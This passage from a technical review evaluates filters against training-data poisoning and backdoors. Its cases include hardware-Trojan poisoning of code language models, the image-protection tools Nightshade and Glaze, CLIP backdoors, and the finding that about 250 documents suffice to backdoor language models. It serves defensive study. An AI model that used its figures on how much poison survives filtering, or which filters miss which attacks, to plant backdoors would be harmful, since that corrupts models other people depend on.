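Rezakhani and colleagues collected 70 hardware Trojans from a public benchmark and recent research to use as poison. The Trojans were in five types of design: two encryption circuits (AES and RSA), a small processor (PIC), a serial-communication circuit (UART) and a memory (SRAM). They used ChatGPT to expand these into 2,500 examples, about 36 per Trojan. The benign code came from an existing dataset, RTL++. The researchers used 1,000 examples to train the classifier, 1,000 to fine-tune the language models and 125 Trojan examples to test them.

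This makes the test unusually easy for the filter. The three sets share no examples, but the researchers do not say that they kept all variations of one Trojan in the same set, so the filter may have trained on variations of the Trojans it was later tested on. It could also have learned accidental features of the simulated data. ChatGPT wrote the Trojan variations, while the benign code had another source, so the filter could have learned something about how ChatGPT structures a circuit. If serial-communication circuits were rare in the benign data, it could also have learned to flag them whether or not they contained a Trojan.

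Unlike the image researchers, Rezakhani and colleagues trained downstream models on the filtered data. They fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and CodeLlama-13B, and measured how often a request with a trigger produced a Trojan. They also tested a second defence, in which ChatGPT paraphrases users' requests after deployment to remove words that might be triggers.

| Defence | ASR, Qwen2.5-Coder | ASR, CodeLlama |
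|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% |
| Filtered training data | 91% | 94% |
| Paraphrased requests after deployment | 37% | 40% |
| Both | 33% | 37% |

The filter had almost no effect on its own. The reported percentages for the five designs are all multiples of four, which suggests 25 test requests per design. If so, filtering reduced the number of successful attacks on Qwen2.5-Coder from 118 to 113 out of 125, and on CodeLlama from 119 to 118. Attacks on the serial-communication circuit succeeded every time, with or without the filter. Rezakhani and colleagues conclude that cleaning the dataset is not enough. The large reduction they report for filtering and paraphrasing combined comes mainly from the paraphrasing.

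It is unclear why the filter did so little. It may have missed most of the poison, even though the test was easy. Or it may have caught most of the poison but left enough for the attack to work, which would fit Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. The attack success rate may also measure something besides poisoning. If some of the test requests more or less describe the Trojan, a model that had never seen poison might write it anyway. The filter's recall would help separate the first two explanations, and a model fine-tuned only on clean code would test the third, but the published results include neither.

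Filtering the training data did not noticeably hurt the models' performance. On VerilogEval, a benchmark of hardware-coding problems, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 37.1% of problems on the first attempt with and without filtering, and CodeLlama went from 32.6% to 32.0% with filtering. Rezakhani and colleagues take this as evidence that the filter preserves useful data, but a filter that removed very little would produce the same result.

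### Running the attacker's own tool

A defender can simulate an attack most faithfully when the attacker's software is public, because she can run it herself. Glaze and Nightshade, which artists use to alter their pictures before posting them online, are both public. Glaze makes it harder for an image generator to learn the artist's style. Nightshade is designed to corrupt what the generator learns, for example by making its dogs look more like cats. The altered pictures are poison under the procedural definition. People have downloaded the two tools more than 8.8 million times, according to LightShed's project page.

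Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, trained a detector on poison made with such tools. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) describes LightShed's training data as pairs of a clean picture and its protected version. Pairs carry more information than a label of "clean" or "poisoned", because subtracting one picture from the other shows which pixels the tool changed and by how much. They also rule out many accidental differences between the two classes, since both contain the same pictures. LightShed uses the pairs to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then builds an image from the compressed version. Here that image is an estimate of the alteration alone.

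To get from this estimate to a decision, LightShed computes its Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the estimate's pixels that have the value i. If the network finds no alteration, its output is nearly blank and H is close to zero. The more varied the output, the higher H becomes. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, give the default threshold as about 0.07, and LightShed flags any picture above it.

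Foerster and colleagues report a recall of 99.98% and no false positives against Nightshade. The test used the same attack as the training, applied to different pictures. That is a fair test if the aim is to find pictures treated with a known tool, and the result shows how much labelled poison can help. *Nightshade* (2023) reports that an outlier detector with no labelled poison caught less than 32% of the poisoned images while flagging 10% of the clean ones. The gap is very large, though its exact size means little because the two tests used different data.

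A tool absent from the training data is a harder case. Foerster and colleagues write that LightShed generalises across techniques, so that a single model can recognise poisoned images. A model trained on several tools may well recognise all of them, but this would not show that it can recognise one it was not trained on. On their project page, they describe the detection step more modestly, as a check for "known poisoning techniques". They also supplied a version trained for Mist, another protection tool, for *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes*. This suggests that training for a particular tool was still useful.

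Martin and colleagues tested LightShed on unfamiliar alterations without retraining it or adjusting its threshold. They added six types of noise to a single clean picture, three from the protection tools and three random. They applied each type using six masks at eight strengths, which produced 48 versions per type.

| Noise added to the picture | Flagged by LightShed |
|---|---|
| Nightshade, then Glaze | 100% |
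| Nightshade | 93.8% |
| Random noise | 77.1% |
| Glaze | 50.0% |
| Random noise, enlarged twofold | 41.7% |
| Random noise, enlarged fourfold | 0% |

The masks weakened the noise and covered parts of it, so these percentages do not measure recall on real protected pictures. At the lowest strength, LightShed flagged only 31% of all versions. The 50% for Glaze does not mean LightShed would miss half of the pictures artists treat with Glaze. The test also used only one underlying picture, so the results may depend on that picture.

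Martin and colleagues attribute the differences to the training data. They argue that LightShed learned to reconstruct the noise of Glaze and Nightshade, and that enlarged random noise lies outside what it learned. This explains the last row of the table but not the result for plain random noise, which also lies outside the training data yet set off the detector more often than Glaze did. Enlarging random noise makes its grain coarser, and detection fell as the grain grew. The figures are consistent with a detector that responds partly to fine grain itself, much as the frequency detector responded to fine detail in traffic signs.

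If that is right, LightShed transfers to new alterations when they are fine-grained, whether or not they are poison. A developer who used it as a filter might lose noisy photographs taken in poor light. LightShed had no false positives in the Nightshade test, which is evidence against this worry, but only for pictures like the clean ones in that test. The detection figures also don't measure how filtering would affect a model trained on the remaining pictures. LightShed is designed to repair the pictures it flags so that developers can train on them, whereas a filter would discard them.

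## Judging data by a few verified poisons, and by none

A defender who simulates poison can make as much of it as she likes, but she has to guess what the attacker did. After an investigation, she may instead have only two or three poisoned examples that are certainly the attacker's own. Han and colleagues designed SAGE for this situation. Several other methods search for poison without any labelled examples of it, so the value of those few labels depends on how well she could do without them.

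### Too few examples to fit a classifier

Suppose the defender has verified 22 images, two poisoned and 20 clean. ResNet-18, a standard image network, has about 11 million parameters, so it could memorise the 22 images without learning anything that applies to other images.

The usual remedy doesn't help enough. It uses a network trained on other data to turn each image into a list of numbers, and fits only a small classifier to those lists. With 256 numbers per image, even the simplest linear classifier has 257 parameters and can almost always separate 22 images perfectly, however they are labelled. The defender therefore learns nothing from a perfect score on them.

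Describing each image with fewer features would make the classifier easier to fit, but Han and colleagues point out that clean-label poison differs from clean images only by small changes, which a coarse description would lose. SAGE therefore fits no parameters to the verified examples. It compares each image in the dataset with them and classifies it according to the most similar ones.

### How SAGE scores an image

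SAGE depends on its measure of similarity, which comes from a feature extractor, a network that turns each image into 256 numbers. Han and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes that is separate from the datasets they later poisoned. Each training step uses four groups of 200 images, each containing two images from every class. The extractor uses the labels of one group to classify the other 600 images by their similarity to that group, and each group takes a turn as the labeled one. Training adjusts the network so that images of the same class get similar numbers.

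To compare two images, SAGE takes their lists of numbers, z and zⱼ, and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(z, zⱼ) = (z · zⱼ) / (‖z‖ ‖zⱼ‖)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Each verified example j also has a label gⱼ, which is 1 for poison and 0 for clean. The poison score of a new image is a weighted average of these labels:

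score = Σ gⱼ exp(s · sim(z, zⱼ)) / Σ exp(s · sim(z, zⱼ))

Both sums run over the verified set. The scale s controls how heavily the average weights the closest examples. It is learned along with the extractor and then stays fixed. SAGE removes every image that scores 0.5 or more.

In a hypothetical example, an image has a similarity of 0.9 to one verified poison, 0.5 to the other, and 0.6 to each of the 20 clean examples.

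| Verified example | Similarity | Weight at scale 13 | Weight at scale 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First poison | 0.9 | 120,572 | 23.3 |
| Second poison | 0.5 | 665 | 5.8 |
| Each of 20 clean examples | 0.6 | 2,441 | 8.2 |
| **Poison score** | | **0.71** | **0.15** |

At scale 13, the first poison outweighs all 20 clean examples together, so SAGE removes the image. At scale 3.5, the weights are much more even, so the clean majority outweighs the poisons and the image stays. If the clean examples are all equally similar to an image, a single poison can outweigh 20 of them once its similarity is 0.23 higher than theirs at scale 13, or 0.86 higher at scale 3.5.

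It is unclear which scale SAGE used. An appendix table comparing lists of different lengths gives 13.05 for lists of 256 numbers, while another comparing reference groups of different sizes gives 3.53 for groups of 200. Both tables appear to describe the same default extractor, whose accuracy on CIFAR-100 is almost the same in each (73.3% and 73.5%). Anyone reproducing the method would need to know which scale is right, because it determines whether SAGE relies on the nearest example or on something closer to a vote among many.

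An extractor trained to recognise classes might not recognise poison, because a clean-label poison belongs to the class on its label and the extractor might place it close to clean images of that class. Han and colleagues assume that the poisons from one attack occupy related regions of the feature space, which is plausible for targeted attacks that alter every poison for the same target. Their results support this. The two verified poisons came from the attacked class, which has 5,000 images on CIFAR-10. If SAGE had only recognised that class, it would have removed thousands of images, but it removed fewer than 1,000, and about half or more of those were poison.

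### Results with 22 verified examples

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on CIFAR-10 against three targeted attacks, each at three strengths, with 500 poisons in every dataset. With 22 verified examples, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average in all nine settings, and the attack success rate fell to between 0% and 5%. Without a defence, two of the attacks, Bullseye Polytope and Gradient Matching, succeeded in 75% to 100% of trials. The third, Feature Collision, usually fails even without a defence.

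The results on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes, were weaker. SAGE found 126 of 250 poisons and wrongly removed 61 clean images. ASR fell from 30% to 10%, perhaps because this attack needs most of its poison to work. But there were only 20 trials, so this was a drop from six successes to two, which could easily be due to chance. In the same test, ASR rose to 50% after filtering with Meta-Sift, which removed very little of the poison.

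The lower recall may be related to the number of classes. SAGE assumes the same number of verified clean images from every class, but Han and colleagues give the size of the verified set only for CIFAR-10. If they also used two clean images per class on Tiny ImageNet, they would have had 400. Each would add to the denominator of the fraction, so an image would have to be much more similar to the verified poisons to reach 0.5.

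Balance between the classes turned out to matter a great deal. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, SAGE needed only two verified poisons to find most of the rest when the clean examples were spread evenly over the classes, and it wrongly removed about 180 to 220 images. When the clean examples were drawn at random, it needed about five verified poisons and wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 images. (The figures for the balanced sets are lower than in the main results, where SAGE wrongly removed about 350 to 500 images in the same three attacks.)

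The formula suggests why. A random draw of 20 images from ten equally common classes misses about one class on average. If the missing class is frogs, a clean frog image has no clean example close to it, so its score depends on which unrelated image it most resembles. If that image is a verified poison, SAGE may remove the frog image.

A few dozen verified examples may therefore be enough for ten classes, but more classes require more examples. With two clean images per class, a dataset of 1,000 classes would require 2,000 images. Web text has no classes, so it isn't obvious what balance would mean for it.

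The figure of 22 also excludes the work of finding the first poisons. In these CIFAR-10 datasets, 1% of the images were poisoned, so a defender inspecting images at random would have to look at about 200 to find two poisons, even if she made no mistakes. SAGE takes much less work for someone who already has confirmed poison from an investigation.

### Searching for separate groups

Most methods without labelled poison first train a network on the suspect data, including any backdoored examples. They then look for examples that the network represents differently from others in the same class.

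Two early methods of this kind are Activation Clustering and spectral signatures. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which a class's internal representations vary most and looks for examples that lie unusually far along it. SPECTRE refines this by first estimating the normal spread of the class in a way that a few extreme examples can't distort, then rescaling the data so that unusual directions stand out. FLARE uses abnormal activations from all the network's hidden layers to split the dataset into two clusters, then flags the more stable one. EPIC instead works during training, repeatedly dropping examples whose effect on the model's parameters is unlike that of any others.

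These methods work when the poison forms a distinct group, and they can fail completely when it doesn't. Qi and colleagues ran 11 backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. Activation Clustering caught at least 93% of the poison from four of them, 66% from a fifth and none from the other six. SPECTRE caught at least 78% from every attack on CIFAR-10, but none from four of the nine attacks on GTSRB.

Results for the same method and attack can also conflict. WaNet is a backdoor whose trigger is a slight warping of the image. Qi and colleagues report that Activation Clustering caught 95% of WaNet poison on CIFAR-10 and reduced ASR to about 1%. Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022), in *Training Set Cleansing of Backdoor Poisoning by Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, tested the same method on the same attack and dataset and found an ASR of 69% after filtering, slightly higher than the 68% without a defence,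 although they had given the method the attacker's target class. The details of the attack and the training evidently matter, so a single published figure does not reliably predict how these detectors will do elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues argue that the labels in the suspect dataset cause part of the problem. A network trained on mislabelled poison learns to associate the trigger with the attacker's class, and may then place the poison among that class's clean images. They therefore train the network without labels. It learns to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same photograph, so a picture of a dog with a small trigger should end up among the other dogs. If the picture is labelled "cat", most of its neighbours will have a different label, and the filter removes it.

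This filter removed 97% of 1,000 backdoored images, along with 11% of the clean ones. The roughly 32 poisoned images that remained kept the attack success rate at 69%. Wang and colleagues reduced it to 4% by putting some of the removed images back with corrected labels, since training on a dog image that has the trigger but is labelled "dog" teaches the downstream model to ignore the trigger. The method depends on the poison having wrong labels. A clean-label poison's label would match its neighbours' labels and would need no correction.

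### Confusion Training

Qi and colleagues object to waiting for poison to stand out, because the attacker has some control over whether it does. The defender controls the training, however, and can use it to force a difference. Their method, Confusion Training, needs a small set of trusted clean images but no examples of poison. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect dataset in the ordinary way. It learns both the real task and any backdoor.
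2. Continue training on two batches at a time. One comes from the suspect dataset with its labels unchanged. The other, the confusion batch, consists of trusted clean images with random wrong labels.
3. Choose new wrong labels at every step, so that the network can't memorise them.
4. After a round of training, set aside the suspect examples that the network now fits worst, which should be mostly clean, and repeat with the rest. Poison makes up a growing share of what remains.
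5. Flag the examples whose given label the final network still predicts. A clustering step limits this to classes that appear to be under attack.

The training loss in the second step is

L = [ℓ(suspect batch) + (λ − 1) ℓ(confusion batch)] / λ

where ℓ is the ordinary classification loss and λ is greater than 2, so the confusion batch counts for more. The wrong labels destroy what the network knew about telling cats from dogs. They do not affect what it learned about the trigger, because no image in the confusion batch contains one. By the end, the network misclassifies most clean images but still gives the poisoned ones the attacker's label.

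With 2,000 trusted images, Confusion Training caught at least 94% of the poison from every attack in the main tests, which covered 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB. It wrongly removed at most 3.5% of the clean images, and the attack success rate fell below 5% in every case. On datasets that contained no poison, it still removed 2% to 3% of the images, so running it as a precaution means losing some clean data.

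The method was less precise with a smaller trusted set. With 250 images, it wrongly removed between 2% and 21% of the clean data on CIFAR-10, although the attack success rate stayed at about 5% or lower and accuracy above 91%. Two of the four network designs that Qi and colleagues tried gave unstable results and often failed.

The method scaled well to ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. It caught at least 99.5% of the poison from three attacks and wrongly removed about 0.1% of the clean images. Qi and colleagues suggest that the confused network has more trouble memorising a larger and harder dataset, so it still classifies fewer clean images correctly.

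The same experiments included the frequency detector, which learns from simulated poison. On CIFAR-10, it caught all the poison from four attacks but only 41% from one with a faint periodic pattern and 6% from WaNet. On GTSRB, it wrongly flagged at least 34% of the clean signs. Confusion Training did better overall without any labelled poison, so labelled poison helps little if it comes from a different attack than the one in the data.

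### What the labels add

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with several of these methods on CIFAR-10. The table gives averages for Bullseye Polytope, a targeted attack, at medium strength. Deep k-NN flags images whose labels differ from those of their neighbours. Meta-Sift was designed to find a small clean subset, but here it discards the 1,000 images it ranks as least likely to be clean.

| Defence | Poison removed (of 500) | Clean images removed | ASR | Clean accuracy |
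|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100% | 94.6% |
| SAGE | 496 | 336 | 0% | 93.8% |
| Deep k-NN | 176 | 188 | 0% | 93.9% |
| EPIC | 481 | 8,756 | 15% | 94.6% |
| Meta-Sift | 84 | 916 | 35% | 92.4% |
| Confusion Training | not reported | not reported | 70% | 93.3% |

SAGE's main advantage is that it finds nearly all the poison while discarding little else. In the earlier comparison using the Gradient Matching attack, EPIC removed over 20 times as many images as SAGE for the same ASR. Confusion Training does poorly in this table, as expected, since it looks for a trigger and targeted poisoning has none.

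Discarding more data didn't always make the model less accurate. In the Bullseye Polytope and Feature Collision experiments, the researchers started from a pretrained network. EPIC discarded 18% of the images, but its downstream models were as accurate as undefended ones. SAGE removed at most 2% and lost 0.3 to 2 percentage points of accuracy. The published results don't explain this difference. A developer with plenty of data and a good pretrained model might reasonably prefer EPIC for its accuracy, if she could accept a somewhat higher ASR.

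The results for backdoors are less favourable to SAGE. All four attacks in the next table are clean-label and poison 1% of CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the ASR followed by the clean accuracy.

| Defence | Narcissus | Wicked-BadNets | Wicked-Blended | Wicked-SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% / 95% | 90% / 95% | 94% / 95% | 94% / 95% |
| SAGE | 13% / 93% | 27% / 95% | 46% / 95% | 34% / 94% |
| Activation Clustering | 4% / 90% | 89% / 95% | 94% / 94% | 94% / 94% |
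| SPECTRE | 12% / 90% | 90% / 94% | 56% / 94% | 76% / 94% |
| Confusion Training | 10% / 91% | 81% / 95% | 57% / 94% | 76% / 95% |
| FLARE | 5% / 54% | 7% / 55% | 10% / 46% | 7% / 49% |

Activation Clustering, SPECTRE and Confusion Training all reached a lower ASR than SAGE against Narcissus, but their accuracy was one to three percentage points lower. SAGE did much better than those methods against the three Wicked attacks, which select the images where a trigger will be most effective. FLARE had the lowest ASR on all three Wicked attacks, but the resulting model was right only about half the time.

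No method in the table solves the problem. An attack that still works on 27% to 46% of triggered images is useful to an attacker, who can often try again. Han and colleagues report how many poisons SAGE removed for the targeted attacks but not for the backdoor attacks, so it is unclear why the backdoor still works this often. SAGE may have missed many backdoored images because they resembled the two verified ones too weakly, or it may have missed only a few that were enough to keep the backdoor working.

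Confusion Training also did far worse here than in its developers' main tests, where ASR stayed below 5%. The Wicked attacks are newer and may be harder. But researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its competitors, and only SAGE's developers have compared it with other methods. SAGE also hasn't been tested on mislabeled poison, which Confusion Training handles well.

These comparisons also don't isolate the value of the labels, because SAGE uses a different feature extractor from its competitors, and some of its advantage may come from that. A cleaner test would keep the extractor and the 20 clean examples, remove the two poisons, and flag whatever lies farthest from the clean examples. If that version did much worse, the difference would be due to the verified poisons. Han and colleagues conclude that even a handful of poisoned examples is disproportionately valuable.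 Their results are consistent with this, but they did not run the comparison that would establish it.

### Millions of captioned images

CIFAR-10 is tiny by modern standards. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) searched for poison in CC3M, a dataset of captioned images from the web. They could still download 2.3 million of its image-caption pairs, which they used to train CLIP, a type of model that learns to give an image and its caption similar representations. The images have captions instead of class labels, so methods that examine one class at a time don't apply.

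In most of these attacks, every poisoned image carries the same trigger, and CLIP places them in a tight cluster far from everything else. To find them, Huang and colleagues draw a random batch of 2,048 pairs and measure how isolated each image is within it. One of their measures, the simplified local outlier factor, is

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ d(q) / d(o)

Here d(q) is the distance from image q to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch, with k = 16 by default, and the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o. If q is 40 units from its sixteenth neighbour, and each of q's 16 nearest neighbours is 20 units from its own sixteenth neighbour, the score is 2. An image scores about 1 when this distance is similar for it and its neighbours.

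Random batches make rare poison easier to detect. When 0.01% of the data is poisoned, a batch contains 0.2 poisoned images on average. A poisoned image that does appear is therefore usually the only one in its batch, and its nearest neighbours are distant clean images. Methods such as Activation Clustering need enough poison to form a visible group, whereas this one has trouble when there is too much. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a poisoned image had plenty of poisoned neighbours, and SLOF's AUC fell to 63%, not far above chance. Raising k to 256 brought it back to almost 100%.

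With ResNet-50 as CLIP's image network, SLOF's AUC was at least 97% for all ten attacks. With a vision transformer instead, it ranged from 71% to 99%. Huang and colleagues suggest using ResNet-50 to clean the dataset and then training any model on the cleaned data. The scan takes 15 minutes on four graphics processors, but the defender must first train a CLIP model on the poisoned data, which takes about 100 processor-hours.

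They also tested whether filtering protects the downstream model. Using a close relative of SLOF, they removed the most isolated 10% of the data and retrained CLIP from scratch. Filtering cut ASR from 67–100% to below 1% in seven of nine attacks. ASR fell to 10% for a trigger that imitates a photo filter and to 15% for an attack with three triggers and several targets. Accuracy on ImageNet changed by at most one percentage point, though it was only about 17% to begin with because CLIP normally needs far more data.

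Removing 230,000 pairs did so little harm partly because some of them were useless for training. The most isolated images included many copies of a placeholder with the words "this image is no longer available", still paired with the captions of the missing photographs.

Clean-label poison was again harder to find. To catch 95% of it, a defender using SLOF would have to discard 11% of the clean pairs, compared with 0.25% for the same trigger with altered captions. The defender would also have to find the right cutoff without knowing which pairs were poisoned.

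The search turned up 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake in CC3M, all with the same caption. Huang and colleagues reconstructed a cake-like pattern that, when added to ImageNet photographs, made their model match 92% of them to that caption. On a publicly released model trained on a larger dataset, a pattern recovered in the same way worked 99% of the time. As a check, they tried to construct a pattern for "great white shark" and reached only 45% and 13% in two attempts. The comparison isn't quite even, because the search for the cake pattern started from a picture of the cake and the shark searches started from random values. Still, the cake pictures appear to have created a backdoor, as poison would, although no attacker planted them. Training a filter on known attacks would not particularly prepare it to flag them.

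The researchers found the cake by looking through the highest-scoring images themselves. This suggests a way to find the verified poisons that SAGE needs with less work. In the test with 0.01% poison and altered captions, a defender would find one poison in 10,000 images if she inspected them at random, but about one in 27 if she inspected only those above the cutoff that catches 95% of the poison. Neither team has tested the two methods together.

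## How much a filter must remove to protect the trained model

A filter can remove most of the poison and still fail to protect the trained model. Wang and colleagues removed 97% of the backdoored images and the backdoor survived, whereas Han and colleagues removed only about half of the poison on Tiny ImageNet and the attack success rate still fell. A defender therefore can't judge from recall alone whether the model is safe. She also needs to know how much poison is left and how much is enough for the attack to work.

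### What a filter leaves behind

If a dataset contains N poisoned examples and the filter has recall r, the number that remain is

N(1 − r)

The fraction of poison in the remaining data also depends on how many clean examples the filter removes by mistake. If the original fraction is p and the false positive rate is f, the new fraction is

p′ = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the poison that remains and the denominator is everything that remains, both as shares of the original dataset. Dividing the remaining poison by the remaining clean data gives a simpler form:

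p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − r) / (1 − f)]

A filter that removes a fraction r of the poisoned examples and a fraction f of the clean ones multiplies the ratio of poisoned to clean data by (1 − r)/(1 − f). If it removes examples at random, r equals f and the ratio stays the same, although the number of poisoned examples falls. If it removes clean examples at a higher rate than poisoned ones, the ratio rises.

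If 1,000 of a million documents are poisoned, a filter with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% removes 950 of them and leaves 50. It also removes 9,990 clean documents, so its precision is only 8.7%. The defender may not mind, because she has lost 1% of her clean data and cut the fraction of poisoned documents from 0.1% to 0.005%.

Suppose half of the dataset is poisoned, and the filter has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 30%. Of every 100 examples, 15 poisoned and 35 clean ones remain, so the poisoned fraction falls from 50% to 30%. If the whole dataset is poisoned, the fraction stays at 100% as long as any data remains.

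### Attacks that need a certain number of examples

Whether an attack succeeds can depend on either the number of poisoned examples or their fraction of the training data. The number could plausibly matter more for a backdoor with a rare trigger, because clean documents don't contain the trigger and adding more of them does little to undo the backdoor. The fraction matters in degradation poisoning, because clean and poisoned examples give the model conflicting evidence about the same ordinary inputs.

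If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, a defender can't dilute the poison with more clean data, but her filter's false positives don't help the attacker either. She can therefore lower the threshold for removal as far as her supply of data allows. If success depends on the fraction of the training data that is poisoned, adding clean data helps, and every false positive makes the remaining poison slightly more effective.

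The best evidence that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents comes from experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size tested. They trained 72 models, using 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and three random seeds per setting. They counted a gibberish backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, by more than 50. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training.

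In the main comparison, larger models also had more clean data. The extra data might have diluted the poison while the larger models learned more from each poisoned document, and these effects could have cancelled out. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained their two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of data, and the attack worked about equally well. In fine-tuning, they kept the model the same and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, which made little difference.

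If 250 poisoned documents are enough for the attack to succeed, the defender must leave fewer than 250 in the training data. For a dataset that starts with N poisoned documents, the filter's recall must therefore exceed 1 − 250/N. The attack failed with 100 documents, so the true threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 250, and a cautious defender would aim to leave no more than 100.

| Poisoned documents inserted | Recall that leaves 250 | Recall that leaves 100 |
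|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.75% | 99.9% |

The attack needs 250 poisoned documents, so a filter with 95% recall is good enough against 1,000, of which it misses 50. Against 10,000 it misses 500, twice as many as the attack needs. To keep the number of missed documents the same when the attacker inserts ten times as much poison, the defender must cut the filter's miss rate to a tenth of what it was.

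An attacker might well manage to insert that much. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a dataset for training language models. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.27% would be over 400,000 documents of the length used in the experiments, and the defender would need a recall above 99.9%. This is an upper limit, and so much poison might be easier to notice, especially with methods that detect groups of similar examples.

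A filter can also have a high average recall across attacks and still miss one attack completely. If it catches every poisoned document from 39 attacks and none from a fortieth, its average recall is 97.5%, but an attacker who uses the fortieth gets every poisoned document into the training data.

The figure of 250 comes from experiments with simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones need more poison. They also found that continued training on clean text slowly lowered the success rate of a language-switching backdoor the model had already learned. The speed of the decline varied with how they had mixed the poison into the training data, but they tested only three mixtures and drew no firm conclusion. The success of another attack on language models, called Phantom Transfer, depends on the fraction of the training data that is poisoned rather than the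 number of poisoned examples.

### Damage that grows with the share of poison

With degradation poisoning, there is usually no threshold below which the defender is safe and above which she has lost. A simple model shows why. Suppose it predicts the same price for every house, namely the average price in its training data. If a fraction p of the prices are fake, and each is higher than the true average by d, the prediction is too high by pd. The mean squared error on real houses then rises by

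(pd)²

Halving the fraction of poison cuts the added error to a quarter, so the mediocre filter that reduced the fraction from 50% to 30% would remove 64% of the added error. But if an attacker inserted 10,000 poisoned documents and 250 were enough to implant a backdoor, the same filter's recall of 70% would be useless, because 3,000 would remain. Partial filtering is therefore more useful against degradation than against many backdoors.

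By the same formula, a patient attacker can do the same damage with fake prices that are half as far from the truth by doubling their share of the data. These prices are harder to tell from real ones.

Research on filtering degradation poisoning mostly concerns filters that learn from clean data or look for statistical irregularities, rather than filters trained on labelled poison. De-Pois learns from clean data. It enlarges a trusted sample with synthetic examples, trains a network to score how well an example fits the enlarged sample, and flags examples with unusually low scores. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested it mainly on one targeted attack and three degradation attacks.

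Chen and colleagues report that De-Pois's accuracy and F1, averaged over three attacks, fell from about 90% to 70% as the trusted sample shrank from 5% of the training data to 0.5%. (Their detailed results put the average accuracy with the 5% sample nearer to 83%.) But two of the three datasets were so small that 0.5% came to about three examples in one and five in the other, compared with 250 in CIFAR-10. The average is therefore weak evidence of how De-Pois would perform with a few hundred trusted examples.

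The accuracy figures also make De-Pois look better than it is. The tests that varied the trusted sample used one poisoned example for every five clean ones, so a filter that flagged nothing would be 83% accurate. Against the attack on house-price data, De-Pois was 84% accurate with its default trusted sample. Chen and colleagues report 98% recall in that test, but their recall, F1 and accuracy are most consistent with each other if "recall" means the share of clean examples that the filter kept. In that case, De-Pois caught only about one in eight poisoned examples.

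Chen and colleagues expected that the poison would not affect a model trained on the filtered data, but they published only detection scores. In *Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense*, Anani, Ghanem and Abdel Khaliq (2022) bypassed the filter using knowledge of its structure.

### When filtering makes the model worse

A defender who looks only at detection scores may not notice that her filter is doing harm. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, measured the harm directly. They trained models that predict numbers, such as the interest rate on a loan or the energy use of household appliances, and compared their test error with and without a defence:

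gain = (E_none − E_defence) / E_none × 100%

E_none is the model's error with no defence, and E_defence is its error with the defence. A negative gain means the defence made the error worse.

Across the attacks, the attacker's goal ranged from only doing damage to mostly keeping the poison close to the clean data. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence. Against the stealthiest version, most of the defences had a negative gain. Even when the attacker made no attempt at stealth, some defences helped only when poison made up less than about 15% of the data.

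TRIM, for example, can increase the fraction of poison in the training data. It fits a model, keeps the points with the smallest errors, refits the model to those points and repeats. This works if the poisoned points lie far from the fitted line. But poison also pulls the line towards itself, and with enough of it the clean points can have the larger errors. TRIM then deletes clean points and keeps the poison. In one artificial example it deleted several clean points and no poisoned ones, so the fraction of poison rose and the fitted line moved further from the truth.

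TRIM also requires the number of poisoned points as an input. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave it the exact number in another artificial example, and it still began to miss poisoned points when about 24% of the data was poisoned.

The negative gains need careful reading because stealthy poison does less damage even without a defence. If the undefended error is already low, losing some useful clean points can easily raise it more than the poison does. A large negative percentage may then reflect a small increase in error. The defence was still not worth using in that case, but the percentage doesn't show that the stealthy attack was the most harmful one.

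Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, a filter that requires neither a trusted sample nor knowledge of how many points are poisoned. It fits a model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and rejects points that lie too far outside the expected range. When poison makes the data less consistent, the estimated uncertainty grows and the range widens, so the share of points the filter deletes depends on how well the model fits.

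BayesClean did better than most of the other defences when more than roughly 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned, including against stealthy attacks. It was only competitive against non-stealthy attacks at lower fractions. DUTI, which uses a small set of trusted data, also did well on three of the four datasets. All the methods protected neural networks less well than linear models, and sometimes made the networks perform worse.

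### Images that teach the model nothing

Unlearnable examples are an extreme form of degradation poisoning. Each image keeps its correct label but has a faint pattern added to it, and a model trained on the images learns to recognise the patterns instead of the objects. Researchers developed the method so that people could protect their own pictures from unauthorised training.

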